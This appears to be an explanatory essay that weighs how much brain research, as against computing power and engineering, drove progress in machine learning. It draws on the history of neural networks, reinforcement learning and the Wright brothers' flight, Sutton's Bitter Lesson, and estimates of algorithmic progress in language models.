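# How much neuroscience has contributed to progress in machine learning

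## What counts as a contribution from brain research

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program acquires its behaviour from data or trial and error, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its most successful systems are artificial neural networks, whose name goes back to mathematical models of nerve cells from the 1940s. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers have constantly borrowed from each other since then, and they disagree about which field has gained more. Zador, Escola, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, reviewed the same history and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain,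 but that most of the ideas passed from AI to neuroscience.

If findings about brains produced much of the past progress in AI, more money for neuroscience should speed up AI, whether or not the funders intend it; otherwise, it will have little effect on the pace. Zador and colleagues want the investment. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), the neuroscientist and engineer Ankit Patel argued that building powerful models no longer takes insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. He cited Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, and he wanted grant reviewers to be sceptical of proposals that promise to advance AI. But he also said that brains learn from fewer examples than current models do, and he thought that studying how they do this might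 lead to more efficient algorithms.

### Neural networks and reinforcement learning in brief

An artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called the weight of that connection, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. For example, a unit with inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1 computes the sum (0.8 × 1) + (−0.4 × 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.7. One common nonlinear function, the rectifier, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.7. If the second input were 3, the sum would be −0.3 and the output would be zero.

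The unit resembles a nerve cell in that some inputs push it towards activity, others push against it, and nothing happens below a threshold. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the forerunner of this unit in 1943. According to the online course neuro4ml, their version was essentially the modern one, except that inputs and outputs could only be on or off and weights could only be plus or minus 1.

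A network joins many units, usually in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The designer fixes the architecture, which consists of the units, their connections and the operations they perform, and training changes the weights and biases.

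Suppose the unit above should have produced 1. Its squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A little calculus gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as each number changes: −0.6 for the first weight, −0.3 for the second and −0.6 for the bias. The training program then moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

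With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.86 and −0.37 and the bias becomes 0.16. The output rises to 0.835 and the squared error falls to about 0.027. In a network with many layers, an early weight affects the error only through the units after it. Backpropagation deals with this by starting at the output and working backwards, layer by layer, multiplying the effects along the way (the chain rule of calculus). One backward pass gives the gradient for every weight, and training repeats the cycle over many examples.

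Reinforcement learning suits problems in which nobody can supply the right answer for each step. An agent observes its situation, chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. It tries to find the sequence of actions that brings the most reward over time. A chess program might receive a reward only when it wins the game, and it must then work out which of its forty moves helped it win. Reinforcement learning describes both a problem and a family of methods for solving it. The agent may well contain a neural network, but some of these methods use only a table of numbers.

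### Brain research, psychology and borrowed words

Neural networks began with a model of the nerve cell, whereas reinforcement learning grew mostly out of psychology. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut animals in cages with opening mechanisms of varying complexity and timed their escapes over repeated trials. The resulting curves look remarkably like the training curves of a modern program, as neuro4ml points out, but the work was animal psychology and involved no neurons. *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI* (Momennejad, 2022) also traces reinforcement learning mostly to the early twentieth-century psychology of trial and error, with theories of associative learning and neural computation coming in later.

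Contributions from brain research and from cognitive psychology need to be counted separately. Brain research, or neuroscience, studies neurons, circuits and brain regions. Cognitive psychology studies perception, memory, learning and thought through behaviour, which doesn't require recording from cells. Writers often treat the two as one. *Wireless Optogenetic Microsystems Accelerate Artificial Intelligence–Neuroscience Coevolution Through Embedded Closed-Loop System*, a paper about tools for controlling neurons with light, opens with a list of neuroscience's contributions to AI that includes the trial-and-error learning of animals. Thorndike studied that learning by timing how long animals took to escape from a cage, so it should not count as neuroscience if the question is what more brain recording would do for AI.

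The boundary between brain research and psychology is not always sharp. *Crossing the Cleft* (Chance, Aimone and colleagues, 2020) describes recent AI advances such as reinforcement learning as closer to "cognitive neuroscience or psychology" than to the study of neural mechanism. Cognitive neuroscience itself falls between the two fields, since it links behaviour to brain regions. Where a researcher drew on both, it helps to ask which findings would have been missing if nobody had studied the brain itself.

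Biological vocabulary is not evidence of a contribution from brain research. An engineer may call a component a neuron or a memory because the word is convenient. Momennejad warns against assuming that every neural network is a plausible model of the brain because it descends from work in the 1940s or 1980s. She uses the label "weak neuroAI" for, among other things, AI work that has loose historical ties to neuroscience but no commitment to adding anything new from biology.

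### Five things that people call a contribution

The most ambitious claim is that brain research supplied a founding idea, such as that many simple units with adjustable connections can compute and learn. Such an idea may shape a field for generations, but it is very general and can be contributed only once. Even if all of deep learning grew out of McCulloch and Pitts's work, that doesn't mean next year's brain recordings will give AI researchers anything comparable.

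A specific mechanism is a narrower and more testable kind of contribution. Someone finds out how a particular circuit works, and someone else builds an operation that works the same way. Advocates of brain-inspired AI usually mean this kind when they talk about the future. In *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran, Summerfield and colleagues (2017) write that they would consider a new facet of biological computation an excellent candidate for building into artificial systems if it were found to be critical to a cognitive function.

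Engineers often devise a method that works before neuroscientists find something like it in the brain. *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* describes it as common practice for researchers to optimise a model's performance first and only then look for its biological counterpart. Gershman calls the match convergence and thinks it a decent clue that an algorithm is on the right track, at least for anyone who wants human-like intelligence. Finding a match later can usefully persuade people to keep working on a method, but it cannot have caused the method's invention.

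Vocabulary is the least substantial contribution. It may still help a little, since a name such as "attention" suggests analogies, which sometimes lead to experiments.

Brain research can also contribute by motivating and training people. Demis Hassabis, a cognitive neuroscientist, held his last academic post at University College London with the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan, the year before he founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Brain research clearly helped to shape him, but its effect on DeepMind's algorithms is much harder to determine, because a gifted person with different training might have founded a similar company. The brain's existence is also a source of motivation. Hassabis and colleagues call it the only existing proof that human-level general intelligence is possible. That is a fair point, but we don't need neuroscience to know that people can think.

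### Four tests

Four tests help to sort these claims. They concern order, transmission, content and replaceability.

The test of order is whether the biology came before the method. Publication dates usually settle this, and they rule out some popular stories. Passing the test is only weak evidence of a contribution, because the earlier findings may not have been used. Gershman illustrates this with the work of Sutton and Andrew Barto, who built much of the theory of reinforcement learning. They published accounts of animal conditioning in 1981 and 1990, using largely the same body of experiments, but only the later one contains the temporal-difference algorithm, a method of learning to predict reward. Gershman argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. His argument is only suggestive, because people can take years to see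 what their data imply.

Transmission means that the inventors knew the biology and used it. The evidence for it is citations, notebooks, letters and the inventors' own accounts, all of which need care. Authors cite some papers out of courtesy and leave out others that influenced them. Inventors' later accounts may be neater than what happened, particularly when reputation or a patent depends on them. A document from the time of the invention is stronger evidence than a reminiscence, and the strongest is a document that shows a researcher choosing one design over another because of a biological finding.

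To test the content of a claimed contribution, we can compare the method with the biological data and see which specific finding the method uses. Recordings from the visual cortex are acknowledged to have inspired convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition networks of the 2010s. Gershman compared the two and found that the networks use identical detectors at every point of the image, whereas the recorded cells varied a good deal in shape and size. He concedes that inspiration will always be loose, because nobody could transfer all the details, but worries that this concession may leave "inspiration" with no meaning. A reasonable standard is that anyone claiming a contribution must be able to name the finding and identify the operation that uses it.

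The hardest test is replaceability, or whether the method would soon have been found another way. Counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the brain research. Independent invention is the best evidence. If a statistician reached the same method without thinking about neurons, the biology at most sped up its discovery. Researchers can also run an ablation, in which they remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs. If removing the brain-derived component changes nothing, its origin hardly matters. But an ablation cannot show that engineers would have missed the component without the biologists.

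The tests a claim passes and fails indicate which kind of contribution it is. Brain research that confirms a machine learning method after its invention fails the test of order, and borrowed vocabulary fails the test of content. A founding idea tends to pass the tests of order and transmission, but whether it passes on content is less clear, because the claim can hold even if little detail from the neuroscience survives.

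### Birds and the aeroplane

People on both sides of this argument cite the history of flight. *Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People*, a lecture from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook for the view that artificial flight is a lesson against copying biology. Zador and colleagues quote the common saying "Engineers don't study birds to build better planes" and reply that the pioneers of aviation did study them. They add that aeronautical engineers do not aim at bird-level flight, whereas a major goal of AI is to reach human-level intelligence. The second reply concerns the future of AI, but the first is a historical claim that can be tested against the papers of Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made the first powered flights in 1903.

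Research on bird flight clearly came before the Wright brothers' work. Otto Lilienthal, the glider pioneer whose death drew the Wrights to the subject, had published *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* in 1889. There is also little doubt that the brothers read about birds. Centennial of Flight's *The Experiments of 1899* quotes Wilbur recalling that the only serious books they could find were by Étienne-Jules Marey and were about bird flight rather than human flight.

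It is harder to tell whether the Wrights' own great advance, control, came from birds. They twisted the ends of the wings in opposite directions, so that one side lifted more than the other and the machine rolled. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (May 1900), Wilbur told Chanute, an older glider experimenter, that buzzards seemed to regain their balance "by a torsion of the tips of the wings" and that his own apparatus would use the same principle. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Critical Twist* (1989) reports that Orville, years later, could think of nothing original that they had learned from birds. He compared learning from birds to learning magic from a magician: once you know the trick, you notice things you had missed. According to The Henry Ford's *What if bicycles held the secret to human flight*, birdwatching never brought the moment of insight, which came in the summer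 of 1899 when Wilbur idly twisted a cardboard box for a bicycle inner tube.

The letter to Chanute is better evidence because Wilbur wrote it years before the brothers had a patent to defend. But he also wrote it about ten months after the episode with the box, so it cannot show that he saw the twist in the buzzards before he thought of it himself. He probably learned from birds what he wanted a wing to do, and from the box how to build one that did it. A less famous remark in the same letter may be stronger proof of influence. Lilienthal had steered by shifting his weight, but Wilbur wrote that watching birds had convinced him that they used "more positive and energetic methods" of keeping their balance. Momennejad would call this a corrective contribution, one that gives a designer reason to abandon an approach.

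The ideas that aviation took from birds have a mixed record. For centuries, people trying to fly copied the flapping of wings, which Peter Jakab of the National Air and Space Museum calls the stumbling block in Smithsonian Magazine's *How We Lifted Flight from Bird Evolution* (2020). In this respect, studying birds may have delayed progress. But gliding birds suggested fixed, curved wings, which worked. The twisting wing did not last. The French experimenter Robert Esnault-Pelterie thought that twisting would weaken the structure, so he kept the wings rigid and added small movable surfaces, now known as ailerons. Modern aircraft still turn by lifting one side more than the other. That could count as a surviving fact about birds or as a piece of aerodynamics that birds happen to obey, and the same kind of question arises with neural networks.

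As for replaceability, Chanute maintained that the bare idea of twisting wings was old and clearly covered by a patent he had obtained in 1897 for a system by Louis-Pierre Mouillard. In a 1910 letter, *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, he still gave the brothers "immense credit" for the apparatus that made the idea work. A New York court found Mouillard's device less of a precedent than Chanute did, because it turned down one wingtip at a time and served only to steer. Ailerons are stronger evidence of replaceability. Esnault-Pelterie came to his by trying to copy the Wright glider, but the British inventor Matthew Piers Watt Boulton had already described such surfaces in an 1868 patent, decades before the Wrights began. With several people so close to the idea, somebody else would probably have had a working system before long. But if the people who made the earlier proposals were also watching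 birds, those proposals don't show that aviation could have done without birds.

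## The case that brain research drove machine learning

The fullest statements of this view come from researchers who work in both fields. Hassabis, Kumaran, Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick all worked at DeepMind when they published their 2017 review, and each also had a university affiliation in neuroscience or psychology. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, which came out as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023, has 27 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. The signatures of people who built deep learning are some evidence for the view. But Anthony Zador wrote the first draft and most of the others contributed only guidance and edits, so LeCun's signature is weaker evidence than his own account of how he designed his networks would be. The two papers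 are also not independent, because Botvinick signed both, and Zador and colleagues cite the DeepMind review to support their claim that neuroscience drove AI.

Put together, their argument has four premises:

- The founding ideas of neural networks came from models of nerve cells.
- Several central methods of AI have precedents in brains or in animal behaviour.
- Many founders of the field trained in psychology or neuroscience, or set out to understand the brain.
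- The brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so studying it narrows the search for a machine with the same abilities.

The claims about nerve cells, precedents and founders are historical, and documents can settle much of them. The claim about the search mainly concerns the future. It could be true even if the historical claims were wrong, because a field that had ignored the brain until now might still gain by studying it.

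### From nerve cells to neural networks

Hassabis and colleagues trace both deep learning and reinforcement learning to ideas from neuroscience. For deep learning, they begin with McCulloch and Pitts's work on neural networks, then discuss two proposals about how such networks might learn, Donald Hebb's in 1949 and Frank Rosenblatt's in 1958. Zador emphasizes learning more in a 2024 essay for the *NeuroAI* series of The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The idea that learning consists of changes to synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells act on one another, outlasted the design of Rosenblatt's network, the perceptron. Weights serve as the synapses of an artificial network, so on Zador's account all of deep learning inherits this idea, whatever happens to any single component.

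This is probably the strongest version of the historical case, because it doesn't depend on any one technique. But statisticians had been fitting equations to data by adjusting coefficients since the early nineteenth century. Research on neurons added the idea that a network of simple units could do the fitting.

Zador extends the claim to computing. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC, which outlined the first computer architecture, has a whole chapter on whether the machine was sufficiently like a brain, and the only work it cites is McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper. This is excellent evidence that ideas from brain research reached von Neumann. It's less clear which part of the computer would have been different if he had never read the paper.

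### The methods they cite

The examples in the two papers range from whole architectures to individual training tricks. The papers claim a closer link to neuroscience for some examples than for others, so the table gives the strength of each claim as well as the source.

| Method | Claimed source | Hassabis and colleagues | Zador and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neural networks | Models of nerve cells | Direct origin | Main origin |
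| Von Neumann's computer architecture | Knowledge of the brain in the 1940s | – | Explicit source |
| Convolutional networks | Recordings from the visual cortex | Direct inspiration | Inspiration |
| Reinforcement learning | Animal learning | Original inspiration | Direct inspiration |
| Attention mechanisms | Selective attention | Inspiration | Loose inspiration |
| Memory that retrieves items by their content | Hopfield's 1982 network | Concept from neuroscience | – |
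| Experience replay (retraining on stored experiences) | Theories of the hippocampus and cortex | Direct inspiration | – |
| Dropout (switching off random units in training) | Random firing of nerve cells | Motivation | – |
| Networks with a separate memory store | Models of human working memory | Inspiration | – |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protecting weights that earlier tasks need) | Lasting changes at synapses | Inspiration | – |

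Some of these sources come from psychology. Hassabis and colleagues say they use "neuroscience" in the widest sense, including psychology and the study of behaviour, so they count reinforcement learning as a success for neuroscience.

Most of the biology in the table was old by the time engineers used it, but elastic weight consolidation drew on recent findings. Neural networks tend to lose an old skill when they learn a new one, because training overwrites the weights that the old skill needed. Imaging studies published from 2009 onwards showed that when animals learn a task, some of the small spines that carry their synapses grow and stay enlarged for months, and that the animals forget the task if experimenters erase this change. The algorithm, which DeepMind's review describes as inspired by these findings, slows learning in the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Supporters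 of the case can therefore name both the biological finding and the corresponding operation in the algorithm. But the algorithm was published in 2017, the same year as the review, so it was too new to have driven progress in machine learning by then.

Hassabis and colleagues admit that anyone reading the AI literature would think researchers had become less engaged with neuroscience, but they argue that many recent developments drew on it, sometimes without saying so. If they are right, published papers understate the influence of neuroscience, though outsiders will find unacknowledged influence hard to check. They have inside knowledge of experience replay, because DeepMind built the Atari-playing agent that made the technique famous. According to MIT's Picower Institute, Botvinick has also said that a paper on replay in the journal *Neuron* directly influenced how programmers design learning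 algorithms. The institute was reporting on the influence of its own faculty.

### The people who built the field

Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) write in *AI and Neuroscience*, a DeepMind article that accompanied the review, that Hebb, McCulloch, Marvin Minsky and Hinton all began by wanting to understand how the brain works. They add that much of the key work on neural networks in the late twentieth century took place in psychology and neurophysiology departments, not in mathematics or physics laboratories.

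This helps to explain why anyone worked on neural networks when most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols by logical rules. Hinton recalled in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that most people in AI thought it was nonsense to expect a network with random connection strengths to learn anything complicated, and that they took logic rather than biology as the right paradigm for intelligence. The brain was a good reason for neural network researchers to carry on, because it clearly could learn and didn't look like a logic program.

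The brain was less help with what Hinton went on to call the basic problem, which is how to decide whether each connection should become stronger or weaker. Backpropagation solved it. Hassabis and colleagues acknowledge that, until recently, researchers considered several aspects of backpropagation biologically implausible, and they review attempts to find out how a brain could do something similar. So the founders' interest in brains seems to explain their choice of problem better than it explains their solution.

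### The brain as a guide to search

Hassabis founded DeepMind on the belief that neuroscience could guide AI, and he defended the idea in a 2012 commentary in *Nature*, two years after the company began. DeepMind later employed a neuroscience team. The 2017 review argues that the number of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast and that probably very few of them work, so an engineer who tries designs without guidance could search for a very long time. The brain shows that at least one workable design exists, and studying it suggests where to look. Zador and colleagues add that evolution has already carried out an enormous search, whose results engineers can use.

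Hassabis and colleagues expect neuroscience to benefit machine learning in two ways, which they call inspiration and validation. Inspiration means taking a new algorithm or architecture from the brain. Validation means finding that the brain uses an algorithm engineers already have. If a laboratory is deciding whether to drop a method that performs disappointingly, evidence that the method is central to how the brain works is a reason to keep going, because the fault probably lies in the engineering rather than the idea. However, the review gives no example of a project that a laboratory continued for this reason, so this benefit remains largely undemonstrated.

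Hassabis and colleagues also specify what they want to copy from the brain, using three levels of description that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished: a system's goal, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. A mechanical calculator and a phone can both add by carrying digits, although one has gears and the other has transistors. Hassabis and colleagues care about goals and algorithms and treat the machinery as less relevant, unlike projects that try to imitate neural circuits in detail. The fact that artificial neurons lack the chemistry of real ones therefore doesn't count against their view. But needing less physical detail also means that psychologists could do more of the work without recordings from the brain.

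Zador and colleagues do care about the brain's machinery when it comes to energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, which a brain would need about 5,700 years to use. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since one trained model serves many users and a newborn brain starts with the results of evolution. Still, the brain shows that intelligence can run on very little power, which nobody could have learned from existing computers. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2024), Zador suggested saving energy by having AI models communicate in spikes, the brief pulses that nerve cells use.

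The argument from search depends on how rare workable designs are, and nobody has measured that. If they are common, engineers will find one without studying the brain, and each major advance made without new findings about the brain is some evidence that they are common. The brain also had to grow from a single cell, run on food and work with slow, unreliable parts, so the best design for a computer may be very different. Even if it is similar, researchers have to know which features of the brain to copy. Zador and colleagues count this among the greatest challenges for their programme, because nobody yet knows which details of the brain's circuits, physics and chemistry matter for AI.

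### What the holders concede

Zador and colleagues acknowledge that the neuroscience still guiding AI is often decades old, and that the two fields exchange ideas far less than they used to. NeurIPS, the leading conference, once covered both computational neuroscience and machine learning but now deals almost entirely with machine learning. The DeepMind review also reports less contact, which it attributes to the growing complexity of both subjects and firmer boundaries between them.

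Zador and colleagues see this as a missed opportunity. They argue that neuroscientists have learned an enormous amount in recent decades, but that funders have paid for the work mainly to improve health and to understand the brain for its own sake, so few people have the training to apply it to AI. They suggest this may be why decades passed between the discovery of how the visual cortex is organised and the use of convolutional networks. Alternatively, AI may have drawn little on recent neuroscience because the newer findings are not much use to engineers. IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, launched a project called MICrONS that mapped part of a mouse's brain specifically to speed up the development of new AI algorithms. Zador and colleagues call the resulting data unprecedented, but they name no algorithm that came out of it.

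DeepMind's authors make a different and perhaps more important concession. They say neuroscience has rarely given engineers a complete solution they could rebuild in a machine, and has more often raised good questions about learning and intelligence and provided first leads towards a mechanism. In their article for a general audience, they also attribute AI's progress partly to new statistical approaches and greater computing power, and call neuroscience an "often overlooked contribution". This claim is much weaker than calling neuroscience an essential driver, but it is easier to defend against Gershman, who accepts the loose inspiration and disputes the rest.

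### The view in 2025 and 2026

More recent statements still tend to trace AI's origins to brain research, but they are more selective about what AI should take from the brain next. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) credits McCulloch and Pitts with accidentally laying the foundation of AI while trying to describe the nervous system, which would make this founding contribution a spillover from neuroscience. The article also suggests that the great variety of cells in the brain could show engineers how to improve AI, so it presents the current differences between the two as an opportunity.

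Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the paper with Zador and colleagues, once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team. He thinks the brain's secret lies in its reward functions, not its architecture, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's summary of *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. A reward function determines what counts as success for a learner. If Marblestone is right, there may be a great deal left to learn from the brain, but the success of convolutional networks and other borrowed architectures is a poor guide to how much, because it did not come from copying the brain's reward functions.

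David Sussillo, another of Zador's co-authors, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and also has a post at Stanford. In The Transmitter's interview *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), he describes how the two fields diverged and where they might still meet. The headline presents neuroscience's role in starting AI as settled. The magazine's caption is more cautious about the future, suggesting that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still offer insights for AI in the long term. Nine years earlier, Hassabis and colleagues had expected ideas from neuroscience to become "increasingly indispensable" to AI.

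The interview followed a citation analysis, The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), which found a real and growing connection between the fields. Two commentaries in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section argue for a larger influence. One proposes tracing the history through the people who carried ideas between the fields, since citations may miss them. This is sensible if the historian can also identify the ideas they carried. The other points to the many design choices in current AI tools that parallel "purported properties of the brain". Those parallels could just as well have arisen independently, unless the designers knew about the properties when they made the choices.

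## The case that computing power and engineering did most of the work

Sceptics about the role of neuroscience make two independent arguments, which need different evidence. Sutton argues that AI improved mainly because computation became cheaper, and that researchers who built human insight into their programs usually did worse than those who didn't. Gershman accepts that insight mattered, but argues that most of it began in mathematics and engineering and then passed into neuroscience.

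### The bitter lesson

In the two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. A typical research project is too short for computers to improve much, so the obvious way to make a program better is to give it human knowledge of the problem. But if the cost of computation halves every two years, the same money buys about a thousand times as much after 20 years. A method that can use all the extra computation will then outperform one that relies on built-in human knowledge.

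Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through sequences of moves. Researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess complained that this was brute force and not how people played. The pattern repeated in Go about 20 years later, except that the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, the sounds of language and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and rely on statistics and much more computation. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and did better still. In vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, but Sutton says modern networks use only convolution (applying the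 same small detector at every point of an image) and certain kinds of invariance.

Sutton infers that putting knowledge into a program helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes from someone who scales up search or learning. He also concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run." In his view, the contents of a mind, such as its ways of representing space and objects, are too complex to write down by hand, so he would build in only methods that let a machine discover these things itself.

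Sutton's essay is persuasive about hand-coded expertise, but the losing approaches in his examples came from experts' knowledge of their subject and researchers' beliefs about their own thinking, not from recording neurons. The essay counts against brain research only if a mechanism copied from a brain would also stop yielding gains as computation grows. It might, because a designer who copies a circuit fixes by hand something that a larger network could perhaps learn. But Sutton writes that he wants agents "that can discover like we can", and research into how brains learn concerns that ability. He also chose his examples for their prominence and did not count the general methods that received plenty of computation and failed anyway. Convolution, one of the few ingredients he treats as worth keeping, is the one that those who credit neuroscience trace to the visual cortex.

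In *Neuroscience → AI*, the slides for his talk at the National Academies workshop, Ankit Patel (2023) asks why the MICrONS project, in which he took part, didn't have a bigger impact on AI. He questions the value of expensive neuroscience experiments for AI, except for a few large projects, such as training models to predict the responses of whole brain areas. He doesn't object to using ideas from neuroscience, since they cost little to test on a computer, and his slides list the artificial neuron and replay memory among the ideas it inspired. He therefore applies the bitter lesson to the value of future experiments, while accepting that neuroscience has contributed to AI in the past.

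### Sutton on language models and squirrels

Many people in AI took the success of large language models, which learn by predicting text, as the best confirmation of Sutton's essay. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, ideas from the brain were a "North Star" in the early years of modern deep learning, but by around 2020 many researchers had accepted the bitter lesson. Sutton is less sure that language models are an example of it. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since people wrote the text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, just as earlier methods built on human knowledge were overtaken.

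In the same interview he said that search and learning, which AI researchers once called "weak methods" because they use only general principles, had "just totally won". But he also said that when neural networks generalise well from one situation to another, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did, and that nothing in the standard training procedure would ensure it. This supports the case for engineering rather than raw computing power.

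Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", based his preference for learning from experience largely on psychology. He argued that psychologists who study animals find basic processes for prediction and for trial-and-error learning, but none for imitation. He also thought that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Dwarkesh Patel disagreed, pointing out that children seem to imitate a great deal and that people can learn skills such as seal hunting only from their elders. Whoever is right, Sutton was using findings about animals to decide which direction AI research should take. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about one 70-year period, which need not hold for the next 70.

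### Dividing the gains in language models

Sutton's essay contains no measurements, but several groups have since tried to estimate how much of the improvement in language models came from computation. They measure an algorithm by the computation it saves. If a new design reaches the same performance with half the training "compute" (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training), it counts as a twofold gain.

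*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted an equation to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating a model's error to its size, the amount of text it trained on and its date. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, this rate is equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. The paper also estimated each factor's share of the improvement using Shapley values, which average what a factor adds when the factors enter in different orders. By this estimate, larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and better algorithms for 5–40%.

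A worked example shows where such shares come from. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that compute in notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and they convert the eight-month figure into an algorithmic gain of 2.83-fold a year. The two gains multiply, so a year's progress is worth 4.1 × 2.83, or about 11.6 times as much compute. To divide that between them we can count doublings, which add up. A 4.1-fold increase is 2.04 doublings and a 2.83-fold increase is 1.50, so:

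share of compute = 2.04 ÷ (2.04 + 1.50) ≈ 58%

Algorithms account for the other 42%. The next table shows the same calculation with two other estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms, keeping compute growth at 4.1-fold.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms or software | Doublings a year | Share of compute | Share of algorithms or software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1.07 | 66% | 34% |
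| Ho and colleagues | 2.83-fold | 1.50 | 58% | 42% |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.32 | 38% | 62% |

The last estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which Anson Ho revisits his earlier work. His definition of "software" is broader than in the other two estimates because it includes better training data and improvements made after the main training run. He gives an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year, which would put software's share between 33% and 73%. Among other problems, his 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. He reports a criticism that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times lower.

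Similar estimates don't always support each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that costs halve every six to eight months and argues that they measure different things, since two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running it.

Better data may account for much of what these studies call algorithmic progress. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using each combination of published model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while improvements in the models reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. They warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered, because much of it went into preventing large training runs from breaking down. That work makes more compute usable, a benefit that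 doesn't show up in compute reductions measured at small scale.

### Why the shares are unstable

The calculation above assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it fails for the most important innovations. They removed components from a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even after adding published estimates for the innovations they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000.

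However, the gap between the two designs widened as the models improved. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extended to the training budgets of 2023, the trend implies a 352-fold advantage for an early type of transformer. A better balance between model size and quantity of text contributes another 3.7-fold. Together with other changes, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, and these two account for 88% of it, measured in doublings. These are bold extrapolations, and Epoch AI points out that they extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

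If the value of an algorithm depends on scale, there may be no correct way to split the credit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual assumption, in which capability C is the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T, with a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here a better algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to use it. Suppose A and T both start at 10, so that C is 100, and both rise to 100, so that C is 10,000. If the algorithm improves first, C stays at 100, and the later increase in compute seems to account for the whole hundredfold gain. If compute grows first, C rises to 1,000, and the better algorithm then multiplies it by another ten. Counting in factors of ten, the algorithm's share of the gain is zero in the first case and half in the second. A Shapley calculation would average these to a quarter, but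 this is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't show what would have happened without the algorithm.

The choice of baseline can matter just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers, all with the same added refinement. Their algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. The level of performance also affects the result. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Erdil and Besiroglu, gives a halving time of 7.7 months for models that reach 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for those that reach 88%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a more recent estimate, which Epoch AI reports as about six-fold a year, but it had too little data to examine the effect of scale.

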